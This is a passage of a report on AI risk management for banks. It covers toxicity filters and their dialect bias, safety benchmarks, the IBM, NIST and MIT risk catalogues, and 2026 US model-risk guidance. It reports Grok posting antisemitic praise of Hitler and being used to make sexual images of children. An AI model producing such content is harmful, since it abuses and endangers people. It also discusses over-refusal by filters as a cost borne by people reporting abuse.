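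The next layer is training on human preferences. People pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the chatbot to write answers that this second model rates highly. This makes abusive answers less likely by default, but the training can still fail under pressure. xAI said that the old instructions led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances.

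System instructions can forbid abuse outright, and they are easy to change. That ease also means a careless edit can undo them overnight.

A safety filter is a separate classifier that checks messages going into or out of the model. The system prompt doesn't control it, so it could have blocked some of Grok's posts even with the old instructions in place. It would probably have missed others, such as "Every damn time", which contains no offensive word and would be hard to flag without the rest of the thread.

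A bank that rents the model behind its assistant controls only the system instructions and whatever filter it adds.

### Why most blocked messages may be harmless

A toxicity filter can be accurate and still block mostly harmless messages. Suppose a filter screens one million messages, of which 1,000 are toxic. It catches 95% of the toxic messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore blocks 950 toxic messages and 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 9% of the messages it blocks are toxic.

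The cause is the rarity of toxic messages, as the same filter's results on other mixtures show:

| Toxic share of one million messages | Toxic messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked | Toxic share of blocked messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |

A vendor who tests a filter on a balanced test set will see the top row, while a bank whose customers are mostly polite will get something like the bottom one. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of harmless messages blocked to 999, and almost half of the blocked messages would then be toxic. But if the bank did this by raising the threshold, more abuse would get through.

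Perspective's scores are easy to misread for the same reason. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised them against data that was half toxic. If the scores were perfectly accurate on that data, a score of 0.9 would mean nine toxic messages for every harmless one. Where only one message in a thousand is toxic, the same score would mean nine toxic messages for every 999 harmless ones, or a less than 1% chance that a given message is toxic.

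### From RealToxicityPrompts to AILuminate

*RealToxicityPrompts* was for years the standard way to test a model for toxicity. It took about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, had each model complete each one 25 times, and recorded the highest Perspective toxicity score among the 25. That score measures the model's worst case rather than its typical reply. A model that writes something toxic 2% of the time has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵) of producing at least one toxic completion in 25.

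The results depended on the toxicity scorer Perspective, which Jigsaw kept retraining without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored the prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models in Stanford's HELM benchmark. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that developers used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the finished models. If Perspective wrongly treats a kind of speech as toxic, a model trained without that speech gets a better grade.

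Perspective's definition also relied on the questionable assumption that toxic comments make people leave a discussion. In one experiment, users spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. xAI's instruction to be engaging therefore conflicts less with Grok's drift into hate speech than it seems to.

The tool will stop working after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw is offering users no help in moving to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers will then be unable to reproduce old scores, although Hartmann and colleagues have published the scores of 5.9 million texts as a fixed record.

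Newer benchmarks cover toxicity as one hazard among many. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests a system with prompts in 12 hazard categories and grades it on a five-step scale from "poor" to "excellent". Hate is only one of these categories, which also include violent crimes and child exploitation, so a good overall grade is weak evidence about hate speech. Stanford HAI reports that leading systems usually earn "good" or "very good". Grades fall when testers try to get around a system's safeguards.

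HELM Safety averages five tests, including the stereotype benchmark BBQ and a set of hostile conversations. Most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, too close for a buyer to learn much from the ranking. The average can also hide a serious weakness, since a model that scored 1.0 on four tests and 0.5 on the fifth would still average 0.90. Grok 4, which replaced the previous version the day after the posts, scored 0.84, the lowest of the 2025 models in Stanford HAI's comparison.

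A perfect score on a toxicity benchmark would not have ruled out the July posts, because benchmarks usually test a model as its developer supplies it, and xAI blamed the posts on instructions that other software added after release. A deployer therefore needs to test the whole system, including its filter.

### Whose speech the filters block

In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that toxicity classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. Part of the problem lay with the people who labelled the training data. When Sap's team told them a tweet's likely dialect, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The same year, Thomas Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all five classifiers were biased against African American English. *Harm Is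 Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews both studies.

In the filter example, a group with double the usual error rate would have 2% of its harmless messages blocked. If the group were small, the overall rate would hardly change, so the bank would have to compare error rates between groups to notice the difference, as it would with a hiring tool.

Efforts to make the models themselves less toxic caused related damage. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu and colleagues found that detoxified models became less useful for text in African American English and text that mentioned minority identities. Filtering contributes by removing examples a model would learn from. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which African American English made up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training sets.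 It also reports that the models used in preference training tend to rate such text lower, so this later stage may make the problem worse.

Later classifiers also show the bias. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a widely used open model and found that it scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. *Not Safe for All* (2026) compared how dialect and typing errors affect the text filters of image generators, using errors that changed a prompt by a similar amount. Marginalised dialects changed the results substantially, while typing errors and Indian English made little difference, so unfamiliar spelling or grammar alone doesn't explain the pattern.

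Current filters built on language models are better but still make both kinds of mistake. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages. They used harmless sentences that resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted a hateful remark to condemn it, and hateful sentences that contained no slurs or swearing. The table shows the results for two of the systems, Qwen3Guard (the 8-billion-parameter version) and PolyGuard.

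| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

These sentences are deliberately hard, so the error rates on ordinary messages should be much lower. Both systems were also used outside their main purpose, which is to judge requests to a chatbot. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety tools. Even so, the improvement over a smaller version of Qwen3Guard varied strikingly by language. The systems were much better at telling hateful from harmless sentences in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

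### Who decides what is toxic?

Every toxicity score depends on someone's judgement, and people disagree about what is toxic. In a study that Sabadin and colleagues cite, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. In the 2026 test, native French speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless French sentences as hateful.

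Governments disagree too. Turkish prosecutors objected to insults to the president, which many democracies protect as political speech. According to FedScoop, more than 30 advocacy groups told the White House budget office that federal use of Grok conflicted with the administration's own policy against ideological bias in AI.

Musk's complaint that other chatbots avoid true statements because someone might take offence is a poor defence of Grok's July posts. Chatbots can do this, and a rule based only on offence would encourage it. But under the published instruction, Grok's claims were supposed to be well substantiated, and its remarks about Jewish surnames were not. People may disagree over borderline cases, but praise for Hitler isn't one, and xAI itself apologised for "horrific behavior".

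Some newer filters let the deployer write the definition of toxicity as an instruction, so a children's charity and a comedy website can apply different rules. Hartmann and colleagues object that this lets whoever writes the instruction decide what counts as toxic, usually without a record of later changes. They would rather define toxicity with the communities it affects and have scores reflect how many people agree. Such a score would show that a case is contested, but someone would still have to choose the threshold at which the filter blocks a message.

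Grok's sexualised images don't fit a definition of toxicity based on readers' reactions. Users produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children with Grok in late 2025 and early 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The person who asks for such an image may not be offended by it, and the child it depicts is harmed even without seeing it. The EU responded by banning AI "nudification" tools. The ban took effect in early December 2026, and regulators can apply it without deciding how offensive an image is.

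### The cost of refusing too much

HELM Safety includes XSTest because a model could avoid all toxic output by refusing every request, which would make it useless. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and a model that refuses the safe ones scores lower.

An overcautious filter is especially likely to harm people who report or oppose abuse, because they often have to quote it. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, the smaller version of Qwen3Guard flagged about two-thirds of the sentences that quoted hate speech to oppose it. At the bank, if a customer complains that a member of staff called her a racial slur and quotes the word, the filter could block her complaint.

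The bank can avoid much of this by setting separate thresholds for its assistant's replies and its customers' messages. The replies almost never need to contain a slur, so a strict filter would rarely block a legitimate reply. Customers sometimes have a good reason to write a slur, so the filter on their messages should be more lenient and should send doubtful ones to a member of staff instead of rejecting them.

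## How IBM, NIST and MIT sort the four risks

IBM, NIST and a team at MIT each publish a well-known risk catalogue, a list of AI risks sorted into categories. All three cover bias, explainability, hallucination and toxicity in some form, but they group them differently. IBM labels risks by their relation to generative AI, NIST lists risks that generative AI causes or makes worse, and MIT sorts risks by subject.

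### IBM's three labels

IBM's catalogue, the AI Risk Atlas, grew out of IBM's *Foundation models* (2024), a white paper by the company's AI Ethics Board. The white paper gives every risk one of three labels:

- "Traditional" risks were already known from earlier forms of AI.
- "Amplified" risks were also known, but foundation models intensify them.
- "New" risks come from foundation models and their ability to generate content.

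The white paper only partly follows the usual split, in which bias and lack of explainability are traditional risks and hallucination and toxicity are new. It labels hallucination and toxic output as new, but "unexplainable output" as amplified. It has three entries for bias, each with a different label. Decision bias, where decisions unfairly favour one group, is traditional. Data bias, meaning historical and social prejudice in the training data, is amplified. Output bias, where generated content portrays a group unfairly, is new.

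The atlas has kept this division. IBM labels *Decision bias risk for AI* as traditional, *Data bias risk for AI* as amplified, and *Output bias risk for AI* as "New to generative AI". A language model that screens résumés could have all three problems. Its training text contains old prejudices, its recommendations may favour one group, and its summary of a candidate may rely on a stereotype. An employer that records old and new risks separately would have to enter this system's bias under both.

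Most of the risks labeled "new" concern what a model generates. The white paper's tables list 12 of the 17 output risks as new and only one, decision bias, as traditional. They list only one of the 14 training and tuning risks as new.

"Amplified" is the hardest label to justify, because IBM does not measure how much worse generative AI makes any risk. In its data bias entry, IBM warns that biased data can lead to discrimination, which is true of any AI system, and gives an example from healthcare, but it does not explain why generative AI would make the problem worse. The résumé experiments don't explain this either, since some language models favoured White applicants and others favoured Black ones.

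IBM makes a better case for explainability. *Unexplainable output risk for AI* cites the complexity of deep learning and training data that outsiders can't inspect. But many predictive models are just as complex, and IBM's own example is models that could identify patients' race from medical images in a way researchers didn't understand. A stronger reason is that foundation models produce convincing explanations that may be false. IBM nearly makes this point when it warns that wrong explanations might lead to "over-trust".

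### From "new" to "specific"

In December 2024, IBM's *Toxic output risk for AI* had the label "New to generative AI". By May 2025, the label was "Specific to generative AI", and IBM's *Hallucination risk for AI* had the same label by June. IBM's index page for the atlas, dated February 2025, already used the tag "Specific" but still explained it as "New risks specifically associated with generative AI".

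The revised wording, "specific to generative AI", is more accurate than "new". Hallucination was not new in 2024, since researchers had found captioning systems inventing objects by 2018. Those systems generated text, so "specific to generative AI" fits them. Toxicity was not new either, since Microsoft's Tay chatbot posted abuse in 2016. But a bank should not read "specific" as "recent", or assume that nobody has experience of controlling these risks.

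IBM also moved hallucination to a different group. The white paper and an undated version of IBM's index page put it under "value alignment", together with toxic output. By February 2025 it was under "robustness", where the other risks are mostly attacks, such as data poisoning and prompt injection, while toxic output stayed under "value alignment". The move makes sense if hallucination is a technical failure and toxicity is a failure to follow the developer's values. Even so, the atlas has a separate entry for "poor model accuracy", which it labels amplified. A wrong loan score and an invented fee therefore count as different risks, although both are errors.

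The definition of hallucination also changed. The 2024 white paper's definition covers any "factually inaccurate or untruthful content", whereas the later entry defines accuracy relative to the model's training data or input. If the bank's assistant correctly copies an outdated fee from an old price list, the fee is a hallucination under the 2024 definition but not under the later one, because it matches the input. If the bank adopts the later wording, it needs another entry for outdated documents.

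Toxicity has two entries, which differ by intent. "Toxic output" covers a model that produces hateful, abusive or obscene content, while "spreading toxicity" covers people who deliberately use a model to generate it. Grok's July 2025 posts fit both, because xAI's instructions made the chatbot more likely to write abuse and users tried to provoke it.

### What an atlas entry contains

Each entry gives the stage at which the risk arises, its group, a label, a description, a reason for concern and, where possible, a public example. The example for hallucination is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented.

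Entries can also link to other catalogues. In the version shown by Bagehorn and colleagues, hallucination links to NIST's "confabulation" and to "overreliance", from a list by the software security group OWASP. Overreliance is the user's mistake of trusting the model too much. The link to overreliance is useful because a false answer usually does harm only when someone believes it, but training users to be sceptical would not reduce the number of false answers.

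Bagehorn and colleagues wanted the atlas to give people a shared vocabulary, show which risks lacked good measurements, and help organisations decide which risks matter for a particular use. They describe it as a starting point for conversations with companies that are considering AI. IBM's *Expanding on ethical considerations of foundation models* quotes Michael Hind, who co-wrote the atlas and similarly argues for a common language among risk managers, practitioners and researchers.

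The labels are helpful for that purpose. A bank that already tests its scoring models can begin with the entries marked "specific", since its existing tests are least likely to cover them. But it may wrongly assume that its old controls still work for everything marked "traditional". Decision bias has that label, but testing a language model that reads covering letters is not quite the same as testing a formula with ten fixed inputs. The language model may also give different answers to the same application. In IBM's *Can we trust the machines?*, Chen, an IBM researcher whose team works on the atlas, advises against basing decisions such as loan approvals on results that can't be repeated.

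Labels based on novelty also need revision whenever the technology changes. IBM has since added risks from AI agents, which take actions as well as generating text, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) lists "agentic" as the atlas's fifth source of risk. Two of the agent entries again concern bias and explainability. *Introduce data bias risk for AI* covers an agent whose changes to a database introduce bias that affects later users. *Unexplainable and untraceable actions risk for AI* covers actions whose causes nobody can reconstruct. IBM labels both "Amplified by agentic AI".

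### NIST's twelve risks

NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists twelve risks "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI. They include environmental damage and help with chemical and biological weapons. The profile is a voluntary supplement to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which applies to all kinds of AI.

NIST's phrase "unique to or exacerbated by" combines IBM's "specific" and "amplified" labels, and NIST does not indicate which of the two applies to each risk. NIST therefore doesn't have to prove that a risk has no precedent, but a bank can't use the profile to separate old risks from new ones.

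NIST calls hallucination "confabulation" and defines it as confidently stated content that is erroneous or false. An assistant's misstatement of a fee to one customer falls under this entry. NIST notes the objection that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to a machine, but "confabulation" has much the same problem, since psychiatrists use it for false memories that a patient sincerely believes. Large-scale misinformation and disinformation, such as a campaign of fake news articles, fall under a separate entry, "information integrity".

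NIST puts bias in the same entry as homogenisation, the tendency of outputs to become too similar. It reasons that overly uniform outputs can be wrong or reinforce bias, and that one foundation model can pass its faults on to every product built on it. The pymetrics study supports this pairing, as it found that a shared vendor can repeatedly shut out the same applicants, whatever group they belong to. IBM treats homogenisation as a separate risk, under "impact on cultural diversity".

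The pairing could mislead anyone planning tests. A bank could compare approval rates by race and think it had covered the whole entry, without checking whether its supplier's model also makes decisions for most of its competitors.

### Two entries for toxicity

NIST divides toxic content between two entries, and IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* reproduces their wording. "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" covers threats, incitement, stereotyping and advice on self-harm or crime. "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content" covers harmful imagery, including sexual images of children and intimate images of adults made without their consent.

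This distinction separates Grok's two scandals. Its praise for Hitler was hateful content, while the pictures in which it undressed real people belong in the entry on obscene and abusive images. The distinction is useful because the pictures mainly harm the people shown in them, rather than the people who see them.

The entries call for much of the same work. NIST lists suggested actions for its risks under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. IBM's data link 30 of these actions to hateful content and 14 to obscene content, and 11 are linked to both. A bank that follows the advice on hateful content therefore has only three more actions to consider for obscene content.

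The reference to "stereotyping content" makes toxicity overlap with bias. If the bank's assistant wrote that people of a certain nationality never repay their debts, the reply would fit both the entry on hateful content and the one on bias. Neither a toxicity filter nor a stereotype benchmark would be a sufficient test for it. The filter might let the sentence through because it contains no slur, and a multiple-choice benchmark doesn't test what the assistant writes to customers.

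### Why explainability is missing from the twelve

Explainability is not one of the twelve risks in NIST's profile. The parent framework lists "explainable and interpretable" among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of its purpose. Bias appears in both documents, as a risk in the profile and as part of the framework's characteristic "fair with harmful bias managed."

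A bank that uses only NIST's profile as its checklist could easily overlook the duty to explain a refused loan. If IBM is right to label unexplainable output as a problem that generative AI amplifies, then the problem is "exacerbated by" generative AI and meets NIST's own test, which makes its omission harder to defend. Research on written reasoning supports IBM's view, since the reasons language models write often leave out what influenced their answers.

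NIST partly addresses this problem in its entry on confabulation. It warns that models can produce false logic and citations to justify an answer, which may lead people to trust the answer when they shouldn't. This treats an unfaithful explanation as a kind of hallucination. The bank would still need to deal with a model that gives no explanation, or one whose reasons are true but incomplete.

The best defence of the profile is that NIST meant it to be used with the 2023 framework, which covers explainability. NIST also limited the profile to risks for which evidence existed when it was written, and it invites organisations to rearrange the list. One arrangement it suggests groups risks into technical failures, misuse by people and harm to society. This puts confabulation and bias under technical failures and obscene content under misuse, which removes the division between old and new risks.

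NIST wrote the profile under President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In July 2025, the White House's *AI Action Plan* recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from the parent framework. The recommendation did not mention harmful bias by name. A bank that copies NIST's categories into its own policies should record which version it used, because a change of government may affect the next version as much as new technology does.

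### MIT's sorting by subject

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from existing frameworks. Its *Repository Update* (2025) reports more than 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks in December 2025, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 from 74 by June 2026. Different frameworks often describe the same risk in different words, so the higher count does not mean that about a hundred new risks emerged. For the same reason, the number of entries on a risk reflects how often people write about it, not how likely or serious it is.

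The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts AI risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. It places bias and toxic content under "discrimination and toxicity", false information under "misinformation", and lack of transparency or interpretability under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations".

Bias and toxicity have enough in common to justify a shared domain. Hate speech targets people by group, and toxicity filters can discriminate against speakers of a dialect. But the repository's description of toxic content, which IBM reproduces, also covers profanity, pornography and illegal acts, which may have nothing to do with any group. A bank that put one person in charge of the whole domain might choose an expert on fair lending who knows nothing about content moderation.

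The domain for system failures is even more varied. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, lists lack of transparency there, just after lack of capability or robustness. The same domain includes AI that pursues its own goals, AI with dangerous capabilities, and the welfare of AI systems. The grouping is reasonable because all of these concern the system itself, but a compliance officer researching a customer's right to an explanation might not think to look there.

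The team assigned each risk to its single most relevant domain, although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that domains can overlap. This makes the risks easier to count and filter, but some are filed where readers might not look. PromptRiskDB's *Untruthful Output*, which reproduces the repository's classification, lists an entry on hallucination under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", probably because the entry also describes deliberately inaccurate output. Someone who searched only the misinformation domain would miss it. By contrast, PromptRiskDB shows an entry on the lack of explainability in generative AI under transparency, where a reader would expect it.

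### What caused the risk?

MIT also classifies risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. These criteria do little to separate the four risks. IBM's mapping of its own atlas to MIT's categories lists AI as the responsible party for decision bias, output bias, unexplainable output, hallucination and toxic output.

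Asking about intent is more useful within a single risk. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, suggests combining both classifications, for instance to find discrimination and toxicity risks in which someone deliberately trained an AI on toxic content. A bank could likewise distinguish an employee who makes its AI assistant write abuse from an assistant that insults a customer unprovoked. The first calls for access controls and discipline, and the second for changes to the model, its instructions or its filter.

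Some frameworks in the MIT AI Risk Repository use intent to separate hallucination from toxicity. A 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues, summarised in the repository's December update, counts hallucination as an inherent risk of language models and toxicity as malicious use. Grok is a counterexample, because it made some of its Nazi references unprompted by users. IBM's two entries for toxicity fit the evidence better.

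Neil Thompson, who leads the MIT group behind the repository, describes it in MIT CSAIL's announcement as "a comprehensive checklist" for understanding the breadth of possible risks and finding gaps in current responses. A bank, for example, can compare its own list with the 24 subdomains in an afternoon and see whether it has left out a whole subject. The repository doesn't show which risk to deal with first, but the MIT team later surveyed experts on that question.

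### Translating between catalogues

A bank may have suppliers that use IBM's terms and a regulator that prefers NIST's. IBM's free software, AI Atlas Nexus, links entries in different catalogues. Each link is marked as an exact match, a close match, a broader or narrower entry, or only a related one. IBM's demonstration in November 2025 loaded 556 risks from several sources.

Toxic output has no exact match anywhere, unlike environmental impact, which has one in NIST's profile. The software treats toxic output as close to both of NIST's entries on harmful content and as related to MIT's subdomain for toxic content. It also links toxic output directly to the AILuminate benchmark's categories for violent crime and sex-related crime, but the benchmark's hate category can be reached only through NIST's entry on hateful content. A tester who used only the direct links to choose prompts for the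 bank's assistant could leave out hate speech, the most obvious thing to test.

No two of the four risks are grouped together in more than one of these catalogues. IBM gives hallucination and toxic output the same label, but MIT puts them in different domains. MIT groups toxicity with bias, which IBM divides among three labels, and NIST lists each of its risks separately. The catalogues don't contradict each other, because each addresses a different question, but they give little reason to treat "old" and "new" risks as natural families. The bank would do better to describe each problem in its own words and note the matching entry in each catalogue beside it.

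| Risk | IBM's AI Risk Atlas | NIST's profile | MIT's repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Fairness: decision bias traditional, data bias amplified, output bias new | One entry, shared with homogenisation | Discrimination and toxicity |
| Lack of explainability | Explainability: amplified | Not among the twelve; a characteristic of trustworthy AI in the parent framework | System safety, failures and limitations |
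| Hallucination | Robustness: specific | Confabulation | Mainly misinformation |
| Toxicity | Value alignment, or misuse if deliberate: specific | Two entries, one for hateful content and one for obscene content | Discrimination and toxicity |

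## US bank supervisors separate generative AI from other models

Long before generative AI, banks used model risk management, which means listing, testing, approving and monitoring models so that their errors do not cause losses. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rewrote their model risk management guidance. The new guidance covers a loan-scoring model built with machine learning, but not generative AI. US bank regulators have therefore adopted a version of the split between old and new, but they apply it to kinds of system rather than kinds of risk.

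### The guidance of April 2026

The agencies replaced guidance from April 2011, usually called SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, traces the 2011 guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how many investments could fail together, and too few independent people had challenged those models.

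The bulletin announcing the change, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew three older documents. One was a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models, with an appendix on compliance. A law firm's summary, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), covers the main changes:

| | Earlier guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks mainly addressed | Assets of $1 billion or more | Assets of more than $30 billion |
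| What counts as a model | Included methods based on mathematical theories | Only complex methods; excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Tests | Detailed advice on particular tests | Leaves the choice largely to the bank |
| Independence of reviewers | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | The rigour of the review matters more than who reports to whom |

The 2026 guidance is not binding, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads a bank to break the law or behave unsafely.

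A footnote to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers "non-generative, non-agentic AI models." For anything it doesn't cover, a bank should use its own risk management and governance practices to choose suitable controls.

The agencies set the guidance's scope by technology, which produces some odd results. The guidance excludes a language model that judges mortgage applications, like those tested in *Hidden in the Reasons*, because it is generative AI, even though it does the same job as a loan-scoring model. A BERT model that sorts complaints is covered because it doesn't generate anything. The guidance also excludes a chatbot that follows a script, as Air Canada's may have done, but only because it applies fixed rules.

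In April the agencies also promised to ask "in the near future" for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of 9 July, the request was still only planned, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

### Managing the loan-scoring model

Suppose the retail bank is American and has $50 billion in assets, which makes it one of the banks the guidance mainly addresses. It would start with an inventory of its models. The entry for the loan-scoring model would record its purpose, owner, data and known limits. The scoring method almost certainly counts as a model, even though it only does simple arithmetic on ten weighted inputs, because statisticians used statistical theory to estimate the weights from past repayments.

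The bank then rates the model's importance, which the agencies call materiality, based on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. A model that decides $3 billion of consumer loans is very important. One that predicts branch visits may need little more than an inventory entry and an occasional check. The bank also considers the model's inherent risk, which is higher when the model is more complex, relies on more assumptions or uses weaker data.

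A bank normally validates a model before first using it. The guidance calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed. They examine whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes.

If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, the bank should expect about 400 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the typical random variation is √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 20. With 520 defaults, the excess of 120 would be six times that variation, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The model may be wrong, or a recession may have hit many borrowers at once, in which case their defaults were not independent. While the bank investigates, it can apply an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output. Here it might raise every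 estimate by 30%.

Monitoring means repeating these comparisons for as long as the bank uses the model. Performance can decline even if nobody changes the model, for example because the bank starts lending to more self-employed people, whose incomes vary more than those of the borrowers in the original data.

A model can pass all of this and still be biased. It could predict the total number of defaults correctly but refuse creditworthy applicants from one district too often. The agencies define model risk as potential "adverse financial consequences", and the guidance does not mention bias or fairness. It mentions explainability only briefly, in a remark that interpretability measures may help validators assess a model whose theory is hard to evaluate. Other laws require the bank to treat applicants fairly and to give reasons for refusing credit. Model risk management therefore covers the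 two "old" risks only in part, even for predictive models.

### Trying the same steps on the assistant

The customer-service assistant is hard to classify when a bank inventories its models. The guidance defines a model as something that turns data into "quantitative estimates". The assistant answers questions in sentences, so it would fit this definition poorly even without the footnote.

The assistant includes the developer's foundation model, the system prompt, the documents it searches and the safety filter. The bank's inventory should describe this whole system and record the version of each part, because a change to any part can change the answers. xAI, for example, blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on instructions added by other software. Some parts may fall under the guidance on their own. A conventional toxicity filter returns a probability and generates no content, so it appears to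 count as a model even though the assistant it protects does not count as one.

Rating is easier, because a bank can ask what would happen if the assistant were wrong. In a blog post on the guidance, Sultan Meghji imagines an examiner asking why a bank rated its chatbot low and its underwriting model high, and advises writing down the criteria before rating anything. Those ratings are sensible on average, but a single rating for the assistant doesn't distinguish a wrong answer about opening hours from one about a mortgage deadline. The bank could rate each topic separately and pass questions on the riskiest ones to staff.

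Staff cannot validate the assistant against anything like a repayment record, so they have to write test questions and check the replies against the bank's contracts and price lists. If they check 3,000 replies and find no errors, the true error rate could still be one in a thousand, as in the earlier example of misstated fees. At that rate, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 replies is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The check would take 100 hours at two minutes per reply, and it is only informative if the test questions resemble what customers ask.

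Toxic replies are even harder to find this way. If the assistant insulted one customer in every 100,000, its 200,000 conversations a month would include about two insults, but a test of 3,000 typical conversations would miss the problem 97% of the time. Testers therefore have to provoke the assistant deliberately, and their results show how it behaves when provoked but not how often it will abuse ordinary customers.

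The bank's loan-scoring model changes only when the bank decides to change it. The developer of the assistant's model may release a new version every few months, and test results for the old version are weak evidence about the new one. The bank can ask to stay on a fixed version, but the developer will eventually withdraw it. Each change of version could require another 100 hours of checking.

The bank also cannot inspect the developer's training data or, if the model is closed, its internal calculations. The agencies acknowledge that vendors of predictive models may likewise withhold their code, data or methodology, but hold that the principles of model risk management still apply. The bank should learn what it can about the product's design and data, and keep checking its results. Since the agencies did not exempt credit scores whose methods are secret, secrecy is a poor reason to leave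 generative AI out, and the lack of a clear outcome to test against is a better one.

The guidance may still apply indirectly to some generative AI. If a foundation model reads applicants' bank statements and fills in the fields that a loan-scoring model uses, its mistakes become bad inputs to a model that the guidance covers. Input quality is part of a model's inherent risk, so a validator could hardly ignore how often the foundation model misreads a salary.

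### Should generative AI have separate guidance?

The agencies argue that generative AI is too new and changes too fast for the existing guidance. Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, told a roundtable in May that supervision needed to evolve as fast as AI to support growth and preserve confidence in banks. The readout from the Financial Stability Oversight Council, or FSOC (2026), a body of senior US financial regulators, also records him saying that the guidance's expectations were not meant for generative and agentic AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has asked whether existing AI guidance is "fit for the future", according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

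Under a badly fitting standard, validators might block a useful assistant because nobody can back-test it, or approve it based on documents that reveal little about its answers. The American Banker opinion piece acknowledges that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing their careful use. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance because it leaves room for responsible innovation.

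The same piece objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. Banks are already using generative AI, and in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Chris Stanley argues that the exclusion doesn't relieve them of their obligation to deal with the risks. Each bank has to write its own rules, and a small bank may have nobody qualified to do it.

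If those rules fail, the bank will probably bear most of the loss. According to the earlier opinion piece, vendors' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees, and since January insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The piece also cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. Few companies used generative AI in 2021, which makes that figure less impressive.

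Others think banks and examiners can adapt their existing methods. Patrick Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have the tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Meghji advises banks to put their most important AI systems through their existing programme. The programme may not fit a system if its outputs vary, the bank did not train the model, or the vendor keeps updating it. In those cases, Meghji says the bank should record the gap and add another control to make up for it.

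This position is the most persuasive because listing, rating and testing the assistant and monitoring it afterwards all make sense, and only the tests have to be different. The agencies could have kept these steps for every kind of AI and admitted they did not yet know which tests to recommend for generative models.

The exclusion has less practical effect than the debate suggests. A bank can depart from the guidance even for its loan-scoring model without facing criticism, and supervisors can act against an unsafe practice whichever kind of AI it involves. However, banks lack a shared method for generative AI. They also might not treat guidance as optional. SR 11-7 was only guidance too, yet the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it counted as a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations.

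### Examiners begin asking about AI

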